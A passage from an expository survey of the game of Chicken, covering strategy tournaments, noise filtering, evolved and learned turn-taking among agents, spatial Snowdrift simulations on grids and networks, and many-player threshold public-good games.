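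The same thesis classifies strategies by the outcomes they produce. A generous strategy yields to a hold-out more often than it holds out against a yielder. A greedy strategy does the reverse, and an even-matched one does both about equally often. Across a whole tournament the two counts are equal, because whenever one program yields to a hold-out, its opponent is holding out against a yielder. Without noise, tit-for-tat is even-matched, since it can fall behind its opponent by at most one hold-out. A program's class can depend on its opponents. Win-stay, lose-shift is generous towards a program that always holds out, but it becomes greedy towards one that always yields if an error leads it to start holding out.

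Johansson, Carlsson and Boman (1999), in *Modeling Strategies as Generous and Greedy in Prisoner's Dilemma Like Games*, entered 15 strategies in four games. When every strategy played every other, greedy strategies did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and generous ones did better in Chicken. They did not find this surprising, because their strategies responded only to earlier moves, not to payoffs, so a given pair would play the same way in both games and only the scoring would differ. With the numbers used here, changing the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken gives a strategy 2 more points for each round in which it yields to a hold-out and 2 fewer for each clash, so generous strategies gain.

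Johansson and colleagues also ran a population tournament, in which successful strategies become more common and unsuccessful ones die out. To win, a strategy must do well against copies of itself, since it will meet many of them, and must resist invasion by the other remaining strategies. Strategies that had started out generous did best in three of the four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the fourth, the compromise dilemma, two greedy strategies took over almost the entire population.

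Generosity is therefore an advantage in other games as well as Chicken. However, *Conflicts in Information Ecosystems*, another thesis, found that Chicken favoured more complex and generous strategies, while tit-for-tat often did best in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Game Theory and Agents* reports a similar effect in a simulated traffic intersection. A generous strategy succeeded in the part of the simulation that resembled Chicken, where agents were uncertain about the outcome.

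### Telling an accident from a change of policy

A forgiving program overlooks some hold-outs whether or not they are accidents, and it would do better if it could overlook only the accidents. Au, Kraus and Nau (2007), in *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, tested a method for this that had already done well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where seven of the nine programs that used it finished in the top ten of a 2005 competition with noise.

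A program that uses symbolic noise detection looks for regularities in its opponent's behaviour, such as "after both of us yield, it yields". If the opponent departs from a regularity, the program waits a few rounds to see whether the departure lasts. If it does, the program treats it as a change of policy, and otherwise as an accident.

For Chicken, Au and colleagues built a simpler filter that can be wrapped around any existing program. After each round, the filter looks up earlier rounds that followed the same pair of moves. If the opponent made the same move in the last three such rounds but has now made the other one, the filter immediately treats the new move as an accident and gives the program the expected move instead. The original move stays in the record, so if the opponent repeats it in the next such round, the filter passes it on unchanged. The filter therefore mistakes a real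 change of policy for an accident only once for each preceding pair of moves.

The 37 students in an artificial intelligence class each wrote a program for a game with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0. Each action had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. A program could see the action its opponent actually took, but not whether its own had been switched, so contrite tit-for-tat would not have worked. The students knew that a game would last at least 50 rounds, but not that it would last 300. Au and colleagues ran the tournament 1,000 times, with each program also playing a copy of itself. They then added the filter to one program at a time and had it play the unfiltered programs.

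Without the filter, the programs earned an average of 3.70 a round. In this game any outcome except a clash gives the two players 8 between them, so the programs clashed in about 7% of rounds. Both programs chose to hold out in only 2% of rounds, and noise caused most of the other clashes. Two players in the mixed equilibrium would clash in 6% of rounds and earn 3.75 each. The students' programs could use the whole history of the game, but on average they did slightly worse than players who ignored it would.

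In each game, noise reversed 30 of the opponent's moves. The filter altered about 25 moves and was right about 18 of them, or 71%, so it missed about 12 of the reversals and introduced about seven errors. It raised the average payoff from 3.70 to 3.74, enough to move a typical program up one or two places. How much a program gained had little to do with how accurate the filter was for that program.

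With the filter, programs chose to hold out against a yielder in 36% of rounds, up from 30%, while mutual yielding fell from 38% to 33%. Combined with the 10% noise, these choices imply that clashes rose slightly, from 7.4% to 7.9% of rounds, and that the opponents' average payoff fell from 3.70 to 3.63. The gain therefore did not come from avoiding clashes. One likely reason programs held out more is that the filter hid accidental hold-outs by opponents that usually yielded, so a program that would otherwise have backed off kept holding out.

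The filter worked less well in a second tournament, of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Only 59% of its corrections were right, and the gain in normalised score was about half as large. Au and colleagues attribute this to the fact that programs repeated the same pair of choices from one round to the next less often than in Chicken.

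### How the winner depends on the entrants

The most successful student programs held out often, whatever their opponents did. This worked because the students' programs hardly ever retaliated. After yielding to a hold-out, a program chose to hold out in the next round only 3% of the time. Against such opponents, holding out brings 5 a round instead of 4, with little risk of a clash. The same behaviour would have scored worse in a field with more retaliators, so this result need not contradict the tournaments in which Chicken favoured generous strategies.

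A small tournament with the 7/6/2/0 payoffs shows how much a program's score can depend on which other programs take part. Suppose nine programs always yield and one always holds out, and each plays a long game against every program, including a copy of itself. The table gives each program's payoff per round, summed over all opponents, before and after two tit-for-tat programs join.

| Program | Without tit-for-tat | With two tit-for-tat programs |
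|---|---|---|
| Always holds out | 63 | 63 |
| Always yields | 56 | 68 |
| Tit-for-tat | – | 66 |

The two newcomers move the hold-out from first place to last, but they don't win. The programs that always yield finish ahead of them because they earn 2 a round against the hold-out, while tit-for-tat earns nothing. Retaliation is a shared good here, because tit-for-tat gives up points to retaliate and the programs that always yield also benefit. In a population tournament, tit-for-tat's share would shrink relative to theirs for as long as any hold-outs remained.

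Other strategies can invade even a population that consists entirely of tit-for-tat. Without errors, a program that always yields scores the same as tit-for-tat, so its numbers can grow by chance. In a long 7/6/2/0 game, a newcomer that always holds out will do better than both once more than six sevenths of the population always yields. García and van Veelen call this route an indirect invasion, and report that every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be invaded this way. The strategy that wins a simulation may therefore just be the one that was common when the simulation stopped.

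Errors can break such ties, because they reveal how a program responds to a hold-out. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken Games*, the economist Robert Sugden (1988) allowed for occasional mistakes in a game that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as special cases. He argued that Axelrod had shown that tit-for-tat is in equilibrium, but not that it is stable.

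Researchers can keep the results from depending on who enters by including every strategy of a certain kind. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* places all 16 fixed rules that depend only on the previous round on a grid. The winner can still depend on the amount of noise. In a related game called Hero, the rule win-stay, lose-shift won only when noise was high. A complete list of this kind also excludes strategies with longer memory. García and van Veelen argue that how new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

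## Agents that learn to take turns

Two tit-for-tat players can start taking turns by mistake, which lowers both players' payoffs in the 7/6/2/0 game. But in some games of Chicken, taking turns is the best two agents can do, and researchers have studied when evolving or learning agents start doing it.

### When taking turns pays

Suppose each player gets 4 instead of 6 when both yield, and the other payoffs stay the same. The game is still Chicken, but T + S (9) is now greater than 2R (8). The table compares four ways of playing the two games.

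| Average payoff per round | 7/6/2/0 | 7/4/2/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 6 | 4 |
| They take turns | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | 4.67 | 2.8 |
| Each tosses a coin every round | 3.75 | 3.25 |

In the second game, players earn the most by taking turns and the least in the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player holds out with probability 3/5, so the two clash in 36% of rounds.

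With T = 7, S = 2 and P = 0, mutual yielding is better than taking turns if R is above 4.5, and worse if R is between 2 and 4.5. If R falls below 2, the game changes from Chicken to Leader, in which a player who yields is better off if the other holds out. Stark (2010) argues that research on cooperation has mostly excluded games in which T + S is the highest joint payoff, and describes turn-taking as a suitable solution when players repeat them.

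### From a coin toss to a schedule

To take turns, two agents must make different moves in the same round. If they start out identical, chance has to separate them first, as it did with the two learners described earlier. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to hold out, their moves differ half the time, so a one-sided outcome takes two rounds on average.

The agents must then recognise that their moves differ. In the 7/4/2/0 game, an agent can tell from its own payoff. It gets 7 if it alone held out, 2 if it alone yielded, and 4 or 0 if both made the same move.

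Finally, the agents must reverse roles after a one-sided outcome, each doing the opposite of what it did last. If each repeated its last move instead, the same agent would yield every time, establishing dominance. The same chance outcome can therefore lead to either turn-taking or dominance, depending on whether the agents switch or repeat their moves.

A complete turn-taking rule is for an agent to switch moves if the two agents made different moves in the last round, and to toss a coin if they made the same move. Tit-for-tat also switches after different moves, because copying the other agent's last move then means reversing one's own. Two agents that follow the coin-toss rule soon start to alternate even if both begin by yielding, whereas two tit-for-tat agents would keep yielding.

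### Turn-taking by evolution

Agents can arrive at such a rule without anyone designing it. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies. Each strategy consists of genes that code for its choices, and strategies that score well leave more copies. Crossing-over combines the genes of two parent strategies, and mutation changes some genes at random.

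Taking turns evolved in Leader and Battle of the Sexes, where genes for choosing differently from the partner spread to nearly the whole population. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategies that evolved had both players cooperate at the same time. The payoffs probably explain the difference. In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, both players prefer either one-sided outcome to mutual yielding, so T + S is always greater than 2R. In Chicken, T + S can be greater or less than 2R, so mutual yielding need not evolve in every version.

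Browning and Colman also proposed a way for alternation to evolve without insight or communication. The turn-taking rule above needs neither, because each agent responds only to the last round.

Biologists have found turn-taking in models of animal conflict too. Crowley (2001), in *Dangerous games and the emergence of social structure*, evolved strategies for a Hawk-Dove game between animals of different sizes, using a method similar to a genetic algorithm. In each contest an animal was either careful or daring, and the average gain was highest when one was careful and the other daring. Two strategies that used memory of earlier contests were especially good at reaching and maintaining this outcome. Stable dominance relationships were more common when strategies used memory, when both animals knew each other's size and when fights were especially dangerous.

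In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) describe the strategies that evolved in Crowley's work as a contest strategy with fixed roles and a turn-taking strategy. Turn-taking did best when fights were not too costly and the animals could not judge each other's strength. Crowley had set the cost of fighting and the quality of these judgements in advance. Franz and colleagues let both evolve by letting the animals inherit how soon they tended to give up in a fight.

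Each animal in the model had a separate probability of fighting each other member of its group. This probability started at 1, so every pair fought when they first met. An inherited number between −1 and 1 determined how winning or losing changed the probability. Pairs took turns if the number was negative and formed a dominance relationship if it was positive. At −1, the winner's probability of fighting dropped to 0 and the loser's stayed at 1. The loser then took the next prize unopposed, which counted as a win, so the roles reversed again at the following meeting. At +1, the winner remained willing to fight and the loser gave way from then on.

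The main simulations ran for 5,000 generations with 1,000 groups of ten animals. Every pair within a group met ten times per generation. Evenly matched animals each lost 1 in every round of a fight. When the prize was worth 1 to 4 on the same scale, some populations evolved turn-taking and others evolved dominance. When the prize was larger, only dominance evolved.

Turn-takers did well among themselves because they rarely fought after the first meeting, and even that fight was short. They did badly against animals that sought dominance. When a turn-taker lost to one, both were ready to fight at the next meeting, so their harmful fights often continued. Each strategy therefore had the advantage where it was already common. When the prize was larger, animals that sought dominance evolved to fight for longer before giving up, and they beat turn-takers more often. Turn-taking survived over a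 wider range of prize sizes when it was harder to find out which animal was stronger.

If neither animal in this model was willing to fight, one of them got the prize at random. Mutual yielding would therefore have given the same average payoff as taking turns. However, a winner and a loser with the same inherited number never both became unwilling to fight, so evolution could not select a pair that always yielded. The form of cooperation that evolves can depend on the strategies a model allows as well as on the payoffs.

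### Learning what a signal means

Two agents can take turns by remembering the last round, but this is harder for a large group sharing one resource. Its members could instead use a signal they all see. The dealer described earlier had to know the game and tell each player what to do. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, instead used a signal unrelated to the game, such as a clock or the decimal part of a stock price. The agents learn for themselves what to do at each value of the signal.

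Their example is a radio channel that only one agent can use at a time. An agent that transmits alone earns 1, an agent that stays quiet earns 0, and agents that transmit together each lose c. This is a limiting case of Chicken in which R and S are equal. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-agent game, each agent transmits with probability 1/(1 + c) and earns 0 on average. Cigler and Faltings mistakenly give this as the probability of staying quiet. If the agents take turns, each earns 0.5 on average.

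Each agent keeps a table that lists what it does at every value of the signal. With a single channel, the procedure is as follows:

1. At first, every agent transmits at every signal value.
2. An agent whose transmission gets through keeps that entry in its table.
3. An agent whose transmission collides with another changes the entry to "stay quiet" with some fixed probability, such as one half.
4. An agent that stays quiet listens to the channel, and if nobody is using it, changes the entry to "transmit".

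Suppose that two agents follow these rules, and each backs off after a clash with a probability of one half. At a given signal value, both transmit and clash. Half the time, exactly one then backs off, and the other keeps the channel at that value from then on. A quarter of the time, neither backs off and they clash again. The other quarter of the time, both go quiet, detect that the channel is free and return to transmitting. On average, there are two clashes and half a silent round before one agent gets the channel.

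With more agents, each clash removes about half of those still competing, so the time grows only with the logarithm of their number. Cigler and Faltings proved that, with probability 1, the procedure eventually settles on exactly one user of the channel. With several channels and signal values, the expected time is still polynomial, and every channel ends up with one user at every value. No agent then gains by disobeying the table, so the result is a correlated equilibrium without a dealer.

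The agents settle who gets the channel separately for each signal value, and each agent is equally likely to win. With one value, one agent gets the channel permanently. With two values, half of all pairs split them, and in the other half one agent gets both. If the signal is a clock that alternates between the two values, the pairs that split them take strict turns.

More signal values make an even division more likely. Cigler and Faltings measured evenness with the Jain index, the square of the agents' average share divided by the average of their squared shares. The index is 1 if all shares are equal and 1/N if one of N agents has everything. With K signal values and one channel, their formula gives an index of K/(K + N − 1).

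| Signal values | Jain index, 2 agents | Jain index, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The drawback is that the agents learn more slowly, because they have to settle every value. In simulations with 64 agents, learning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of values. The agents could also divide the values more evenly if those that already had many backed off more readily.

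Cigler and Faltings compared their method with two general learning algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour according to how much better other actions would have done. Play under these algorithms provably approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which includes both taking turns and fixed assignments. In every run the agents settled on a fixed assignment, in which the same agents always used the channels and the rest never did.

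*Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar approach with agents that have a common goal.

In this 2019 work, a module sends all the agents a common signal, and an extra term in their training encourages them to use it to coordinate.

### Missed turns, newcomers and greedy partners

Two agents that follow the turn-taking rule recover from mistakes, but they lose points before they do. If one of them yields in the 7/4/2/0 game when it should have held out, both have yielded, so they toss coins until their moves differ again, which wastes one more round on average. Together they lose about 6 points. If an agent instead holds out twice in a row, both hold out before the coin tosses begin, and together they lose about 14. The agent that took the extra turn loses 5.75 of this and its partner 8.25, so taking one extra turn leaves an agent worse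 off.

Always holding out doesn't pay against a turn-taker either. The two clash in two rounds out of three and the turn-taker yields in the third, so the partner averages 2.33 a round instead of 4.5. The turn-taker earns only 0.67, when it could get 2 by always yielding, so like tit-for-tat it deters exploitation by accepting a lower payoff.

The signal-based procedure offers less protection. If one of two agents misses its turn, the other finds the channel free and claims that signal value too. They clash the next time the value comes up, and half the time the agent that missed its turn loses the value permanently. An agent that transmits once at its partner's value has a one in four chance of ending up with it. An agent that never backs off gets every value, after an average of two clashes for each one its partner held. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge this weakness and assume that the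 agents are willing to cooperate. They suggest charging agents for using the resource, so that a rational agent would be indifferent between using it and yielding.

Newcomers can also upset the division. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one at a time, each after the others had settled. When newcomers to a single channel tried to transmit at every signal value, the last quarter to arrive ended up using the channel about 4.5 times as much as the first quarter, because a newcomer contests every value while each established agent defends only its own. When newcomers tried only as many values as an average established agent held, the last quarter used the channel about a fifth as much as the first. The newcomers clashed at every value they tried, whereas the established agents clashed at only a few of theirs and so gave up fewer.

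Cigler and Faltings also simulated 32 agents that occasionally forgot everything and started again. With one channel and 160 signal values, performance fell to about the level of random access when each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of restarting in any round. With 32 values, the agents could tolerate about ten times as many restarts. More signal values make the schedule longer and fairer, but the agents need more time to rebuild it. The agents coped better with errors in the signal, and their use of the channel dropped only when each agent misread about one signal in ten.

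### Reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners have often failed to take turns without a signal. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested them in a race for a jar of honey. At each step, an agent either moves towards the jar or stays put. An agent that gets there alone earns 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small reward, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Each agent learned separately, using Q-learning.

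Papadopoulos and colleagues measured turn-taking over every run of n consecutive races among n agents. One of their scores multiplies the number of races with a sole winner by the number of different agents that reached the jar, then divides by n². Perfect rotation scores 1. With three agents, the Q-learners scored 0.200, while agents that moved at random scored 0.545. Learners that used a neural network did no better, at 0.197.

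The gap between the Q-learners and random play grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. Letting the agents remember who had won the previous race reduced the gap to 10% with ten agents, but it was still 76% with five. A common measure of fairness, the lowest total reward divided by the highest among agents that earned anything, was often above 0.9 despite these failures, because agents that keep colliding can earn similar amounts without taking turns.

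However, the race gives agents less reason to yield than Chicken does. With two agents, one that yields while the other wins gets nothing, as both do in a clash, so the payoff for yielding (S) equals the payoff for a clash (P). With more agents, an agent gets more by joining a partial tie than by staying out. Within a single race, an agent at the last step before the jar therefore never does worse by moving. These learners didn't discover the long-term benefit of rotating, but they might in a game where a clash is worse than yielding.

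Some learning agents have also failed to settle into taking turns in Chicken itself. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents that could respond to the last two rounds ended up with either pure strategies or mixed strategies with probabilities of about 0.8 or 0.6 for both agents. The turn-taking rule needs less than two rounds of memory, so a lack of memory cannot explain the failure.

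Earlier experiments suggest that agents may take turns more easily if they can see each other commit to a choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe work on Battle of the Exes, a game in which two players get nothing if they choose the same option and unequal rewards if they choose different ones. People took turns much more often when they moved gradually towards their choices and could watch each other approach. In a version of the game with this gradual movement, learning agents also took turns once the researchers made them averse to losses.

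Another approach is to add a mediator. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this to Q-learners in two- and four-player Chicken, and evaluated the outcome by the welfare of the worst-off player. The mediator included an extra incentive at the end of the game to counter changes in the agents' behaviour at that stage.

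## Agents on a grid that copy successful neighbours

In many simulations of Chicken, each agent has a fixed place on a grid, plays the same action against all its neighbours, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earned more. These agents lack the signal, mediator or memory of the last round that other agents use to coordinate turn-taking. Having fixed neighbours helps cooperation survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that it often hinders cooperation in the Snowdrift game.

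### The grid and the copying rule

Doebeli and Hauert describe the model in their review of the following year. Every site on a square grid holds one agent, which has four neighbours, or eight if diagonal ones count. An agent updates its action in three steps:

1. It averages its payoff over the games with all its neighbours.
2. It picks one neighbour at random and looks at that neighbour's average payoff.
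3. It compares the two payoffs and adopts the neighbour's action with a probability that depends on them.

If every agent were a neighbour of every other, this rule would reproduce the replicator dynamics, and a share c/(2b − c) of the agents would hold out. So if a different share holds out on the grid, the fixed neighbours cause the difference.

Doebeli and Hauert varied this ratio from 0 to 1. When it was very low, more agents yielded on the grid than in a mixed population. At moderate values fewer did, and at high values none did, although a mixed population would always keep some yielders. The pattern held whether the agents updated one at a time or all at once. EvoLudo, a website with interactive versions of such models, describes the same reduction in yielding when each agent has its own probability of yielding and all agents update at once.

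In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hold-outs take over a mixed population completely, but yielders can survive on a grid. According to Hauert, they generally do so only if the net benefit of mutual yielding is more than ten times the cost of yielding.

### Compact clusters and thin branches

Taylor and Day (2004) point out in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?* that most explanations of cooperation involve some way for cooperative individuals to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Copying on a grid can do this, because an agent that copies its neighbour ends up next to an agent of its own kind. How much a yielder gains from having other yielders as neighbours depends on the game.

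The table gives an agent's total payoff from games with four neighbours. The benefit b is 1 in both games, and the cost c is 0.6 in the Snowdrift game and 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a yielder loses c in every game and gives b to its partner.

| Neighbours that yield | Yielder, Snowdrift | Yielder, Prisoner's Dilemma | Hold-out, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
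| 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each additional yielding neighbour is worth 1 to yielders and hold-outs alike. In Snowdrift, it is still worth 1 to a hold-out but only 0.3 to a yielder, which would have got home anyway and just saves half the shovelling. Yielders therefore gain much less from having each other as neighbours in Snowdrift.

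In Snowdrift, a lone yielder earns 1.6 and each hold-out beside it earns 1, so yielding spreads. Once one hold-out has copied the yielder, both yielders earn 1.9 and the hold-outs around them still earn 1. Yielding can therefore keep spreading outwards from an exposed yielder with only one yielding neighbour, and a bump on the edge of a cluster becomes a branch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same exposed yielder earns 0.8 and the hold-out in front of it earns 1, so the bump tends to disappear and the edge stays smooth.

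Hold-outs do well in the spaces between the branches. If a cluster bends, the hold-out in the corner may touch two yielders and earn 2. It has no reason to copy a yielder at the end of a branch, which earns 1.9, and that yielder may copy it instead. A hold-out that touches three yielders earns 3, more than any yielder can earn. Clusters therefore stay thin, with a long border along which hold-outs can exploit them.

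In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) produced these shapes in larger simulations. They placed a small square of yielders in the middle of a grid of hold-outs, where each agent had eight neighbours and copied those with higher payoffs with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. When the burden of yielding was small, the yielders spread as one large cluster with some hold-outs inside it, in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. As the burden grew, the cluster broke into pieces. These were compact in the Prisoner's Dilemma but small and branching in Snowdrift, where most consisted of one or two agents when the burden was almost large enough to eliminate the yielders.

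The two games also differed in how yielding died out. A lone yielder in Snowdrift can survive among hold-outs if its payoff from eight games, 8(b − c), is at least the b that each neighbour earns from it. This holds when c/(2b − c) is at most 7/9, or about 0.78, which closely matched the simulations. The size of the initial square made no difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, yielders had to start in a cluster to survive. When c/b was 0.14, just below the limit of about 0.15, only clusters of about 60 or more survived.

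A rough calculation by Doebeli and Hauert gives a similar limit for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rare yielder on a grid has on average about one yielding neighbour, so it gains b once and loses c with each of its n neighbours. It can spread only if b exceeds nc, so with eight neighbours c/b must be below 0.125.

Fu and colleagues measured the shape of clusters by taking the share of yielders' neighbours that yield and subtracting the share that hold out. In Snowdrift at higher costs the result was negative, which they interpreted as a sign that yielders meet each other too rarely. But the result would also be negative if agents were placed at random and fewer than half of them yielded. Hauert's comparison is more convincing because it accounts for the number of yielders. In one of his simulations, based on groups of five, a third of the agents yielded, and groups with many yielders were rarer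 than they would be if the same share of yielders were placed at random.

### Fewer yielders and more clashes

These studies mostly count yielders, but the number of clashes also depends on where the yielders are. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, a mixed population has 57% yielders, and 18% of meetings are clashes. If the yielders on a grid were spread out so that each had only hold-outs as neighbours, 41% yielders would be enough to keep clashes at 18%, because no effort would be wasted on meetings between two yielders.

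In Snowdrift, a pair earns the same total from any meeting without a clash, so the average payoff depends only on the number of clashes. Yielding could therefore fall moderately on the grid without leaving the agents worse off, if thin branches put enough of the yielders next to hold-outs. The agents are certain to lose only where yielding disappears. Just above the limit of 7/9 that Fu and colleagues found, every meeting on the grid is a clash, compared with about 60% in a mixed population.

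### Changing the copying rule

One objection is that the finding depends on how agents update their strategies. Doebeli and Hauert considered it robust to changes in the update rule and in the size of the neighbourhood. Fu and colleagues got the same results with a noisier rule, under which an agent sometimes copies a neighbour that earned less. But under all these rules, an agent compares itself with a neighbour it has just played against.

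Hauert's simulations a year after the review included two rules that work differently. In a birth–death process, the program picks an agent with a probability proportional to its payoff and replaces a random neighbour with a copy of it. In a death–birth process, the program first removes a random agent, then fills the empty site with a copy of one of its neighbours, with better odds for those that earned more.

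He had agents play the version of Snowdrift from his yeast example, in which each further contribution adds less. They played in groups of five drawn from their own neighbourhood. The table shows what happened on the grid under three settings, each of which would leave half of a mixed population yielding.

| Value of each contribution relative to the one before | Comparison with a neighbour | Birth–death and death–birth |
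|---|---|---|
| 0 | about a third yield | more than half yield |
| 0.5 | about half yield | more than half yield |
| 0.8 | most yield | more than half yield |

Over the whole range of costs, fixed neighbours did less harm under birth–death and almost none under death–birth. The rule also had a large effect in a setting that amounted to a Prisoner's Dilemma. About a third of the agents yielded when they compared themselves with a neighbour, compared with 18% under birth–death and 90% under death–birth.

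In Hauert's explanation, death–birth succeeds because two agents competing for an empty site are usually not neighbours, so the yielder's work has not raised its rival's payoff. When a yielder instead compares payoffs with a hold-out next to it, its work has raised the hold-out's payoff.

The corner in the earlier example shows how this fills in a cluster. The hold-out there touches two yielders and earns 2, so it resists both under the comparison rule. If it is removed, the two yielders, which earned 1.9 each, compete for its site with two hold-outs further out. Those hold-outs touch no yielders and earned nothing, so a yielder takes the corner.

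The objection is partly right, because fixed neighbours reduce yielding in Snowdrift under some rules but not all, so the review's claim of robustness was too broad. However, the reduction appears with four or eight neighbours, with simultaneous or one-by-one updates, and with or without noise, as long as agents compare their payoffs with those of the neighbours they play. People or programs could well imitate each other this way, whereas the death–birth rule better fits organisms that die and leave a space.

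### Changing the network

Iyer and Killingback came to a more favourable conclusion about fixed neighbours. They ran simulations on several kinds of random network, each with 10,000 agents, and on four real networks. To compare networks, they averaged the share of yielders over all values of c/b between 0 and 1. In a mixed Snowdrift population this average is 2 − ln 4, or 0.614.

All four real networks exceeded that figure. The average was much higher on a network of physicists who had written papers together and on a map of the internet, where agents had just over five neighbours each. It was only slightly higher among astrophysicists, with 23 neighbours, and Facebook users, with 48. On the random networks, when c/b was 0.75, the share of yielders also fell towards the mixed population's 40% as the number of neighbours rose to 20, because an agent with many neighbours meets something close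 to a cross-section of the population.

Iyer and Killingback conclude that the harm Hauert and Doebeli found appears to be limited to grids. But their study did not include a grid, and it also changed how agents earned their payoffs by having each agent play one randomly chosen neighbour, instead of all of them, before each comparison.

This makes it easier for clusters to fill in. The hold-out in the corner, with two yielders among its four neighbours, now earns nothing half the time, and when that happens, even a yielder at the end of a branch has done better. Suppose an agent switches with a probability equal to the difference in payoff, much like one of the rules Iyer and Killingback tried. When the two agents are compared, the hold-out copies the yielder 24% of the time and the yielder copies the hold-out 26%. If both averaged their payoffs over all their neighbours, the hold-out would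 never switch.

Random partners cannot be the whole explanation, because Hauert's agents also drew their groups at random and still yielded less under some conditions. The structure of the network may also contribute. A random network has few short loops, so a hold-out rarely borders two branches of the same small cluster. Running the same rule on a grid and on a random network, with the same number of neighbours, could separate the two causes.

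Other features of the network mattered less. Yielding hardly changed when more of an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and it was slightly lower on networks where a few agents had very many neighbours. The boost to yielding mentioned earlier for such networks arises when agents add up their earnings from all their games, but here an agent's payoff came from a single game.

### Memory, experiments and better replies

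When agents compare only their latest payoffs, their cooperation can depend heavily on the network. In *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies*, Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008) had agents copy whichever neighbour had earned most in the last round. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game with 225 agents, changing 37 of the 900 links completely altered the number and location of cooperators.

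Wang and colleagues then changed the rule in two ways. Agents that compared earnings from all past rounds cooperated more, but the differences between networks grew. Adding a small chance that an agent would do the opposite of the neighbour it had picked made cooperation levels more similar across networks. Q-learners, which also try other actions occasionally, cooperated at a fairly steady level on all the networks, even when the temptation to hold out was high. The researchers present detailed figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma and report similar patterns in Hawk-Dove.

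Occasional experiments matter because copying cannot bring back an action that no agent still uses. In Snowdrift with four neighbours, yielding can spread again from a single agent if c is less than three quarters of b. If c is higher, that agent's neighbours earn more than it does, and it is likely to copy them before yielding spreads.

*The Evolution of Cellar Automaton based on Dilemmma Games with Selfish Strategy* (Toyota, 2005) simulated Chicken on a small grid where each agent had four neighbours. Instead of copying a neighbour, an agent switched actions only if the other action would have given it a higher payoff against its neighbours' current actions. When agents updated in a fixed order and without noise, they generally settled into a checkerboard of yielders and hold-outs, so half of them yielded and no two neighbours clashed. When they updated in random order, the share of yielders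 ranged from 33% to 65%, depending on the payoffs.

With b = 1 and c = 0.6, a yielder on the checkerboard earns 1.6 and would earn nothing by holding out. A hold-out earns 4 and would earn 2.8 by yielding, so no agent gains by switching. The average payoff is 2.8, the same as if everyone yielded.

Copying would destroy the checkerboard. Each yielder sees four neighbours that earn 4, but if it copies one of them, it becomes a hold-out surrounded by hold-outs and earns nothing. A neighbour's payoff is a poor guide in Chicken, since the neighbour may be doing well only because the agent next to it yields. An agent that compares its own options avoids this mistake, but on the checkerboard it may also have to keep yielding to neighbours that earn two and a half times as much.

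## Many agents and one shared good

The agents on a grid played Chicken in pairs or in small groups of neighbours. But a large group often depends on a single good and needs only some of its members to contribute to it. An agent in such a group has to guess how many others will contribute, and its own contribution is less likely to decide whether the good is provided.

### When only some need to contribute

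The political scientist Michael Taylor extended Chicken to many players in the 1980s. In his version, some members of a group must contribute or everyone goes without the good. Each member would rather leave this to others, but would also rather contribute than lose the good. FAO's lobbying case is the smallest example, since it has two fishermen and only one needs to lobby.

Suppose instead that there are ten fishermen, protection from the trawlers is worth 8 to each, and getting it requires three of them to lobby at a cost of 4 each. If exactly three lobby, nobody gains by changing. A lobbyist who stayed at home would drop from 4 to 0 because protection would fail, and the other seven already get 8 without lobbying. There are 120 such equilibria, one for each possible trio, and the payoffs don't favour any of them. Palfrey and Rosenthal found in *Participation and the provision of discrete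 public goods* that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium in games of this kind.

But if the good needs more than one contributor, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since a fisherman who lobbies alone loses 4 and gets nothing. In two-player Chicken, by contrast, a player who expects the other to hold out always prefers to yield. The ten fishermen therefore have to settle who will lobby and give each lobbyist reason to expect two others to join him.

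A refund for contributors whose effort fails would remove the risk of contributing for nothing. However, Palfrey and Rosenthal found that a refund preserves every existing pure-strategy equilibrium and can add others. For example, only one man offering to lobby becomes an equilibrium, because he loses nothing by offering and no other man can make up the shortfall alone.

Leaving the choice to chance doesn't work here either. If every fisherman lobbies with the same probability, one man's lobbying changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other nine also lobby. The chance of that is at most 31%, so lobbying gains him at most about 2.4 on average and costs him 4. Without a refund, the only equilibrium in which all ten behave alike is the one where nobody lobbies.

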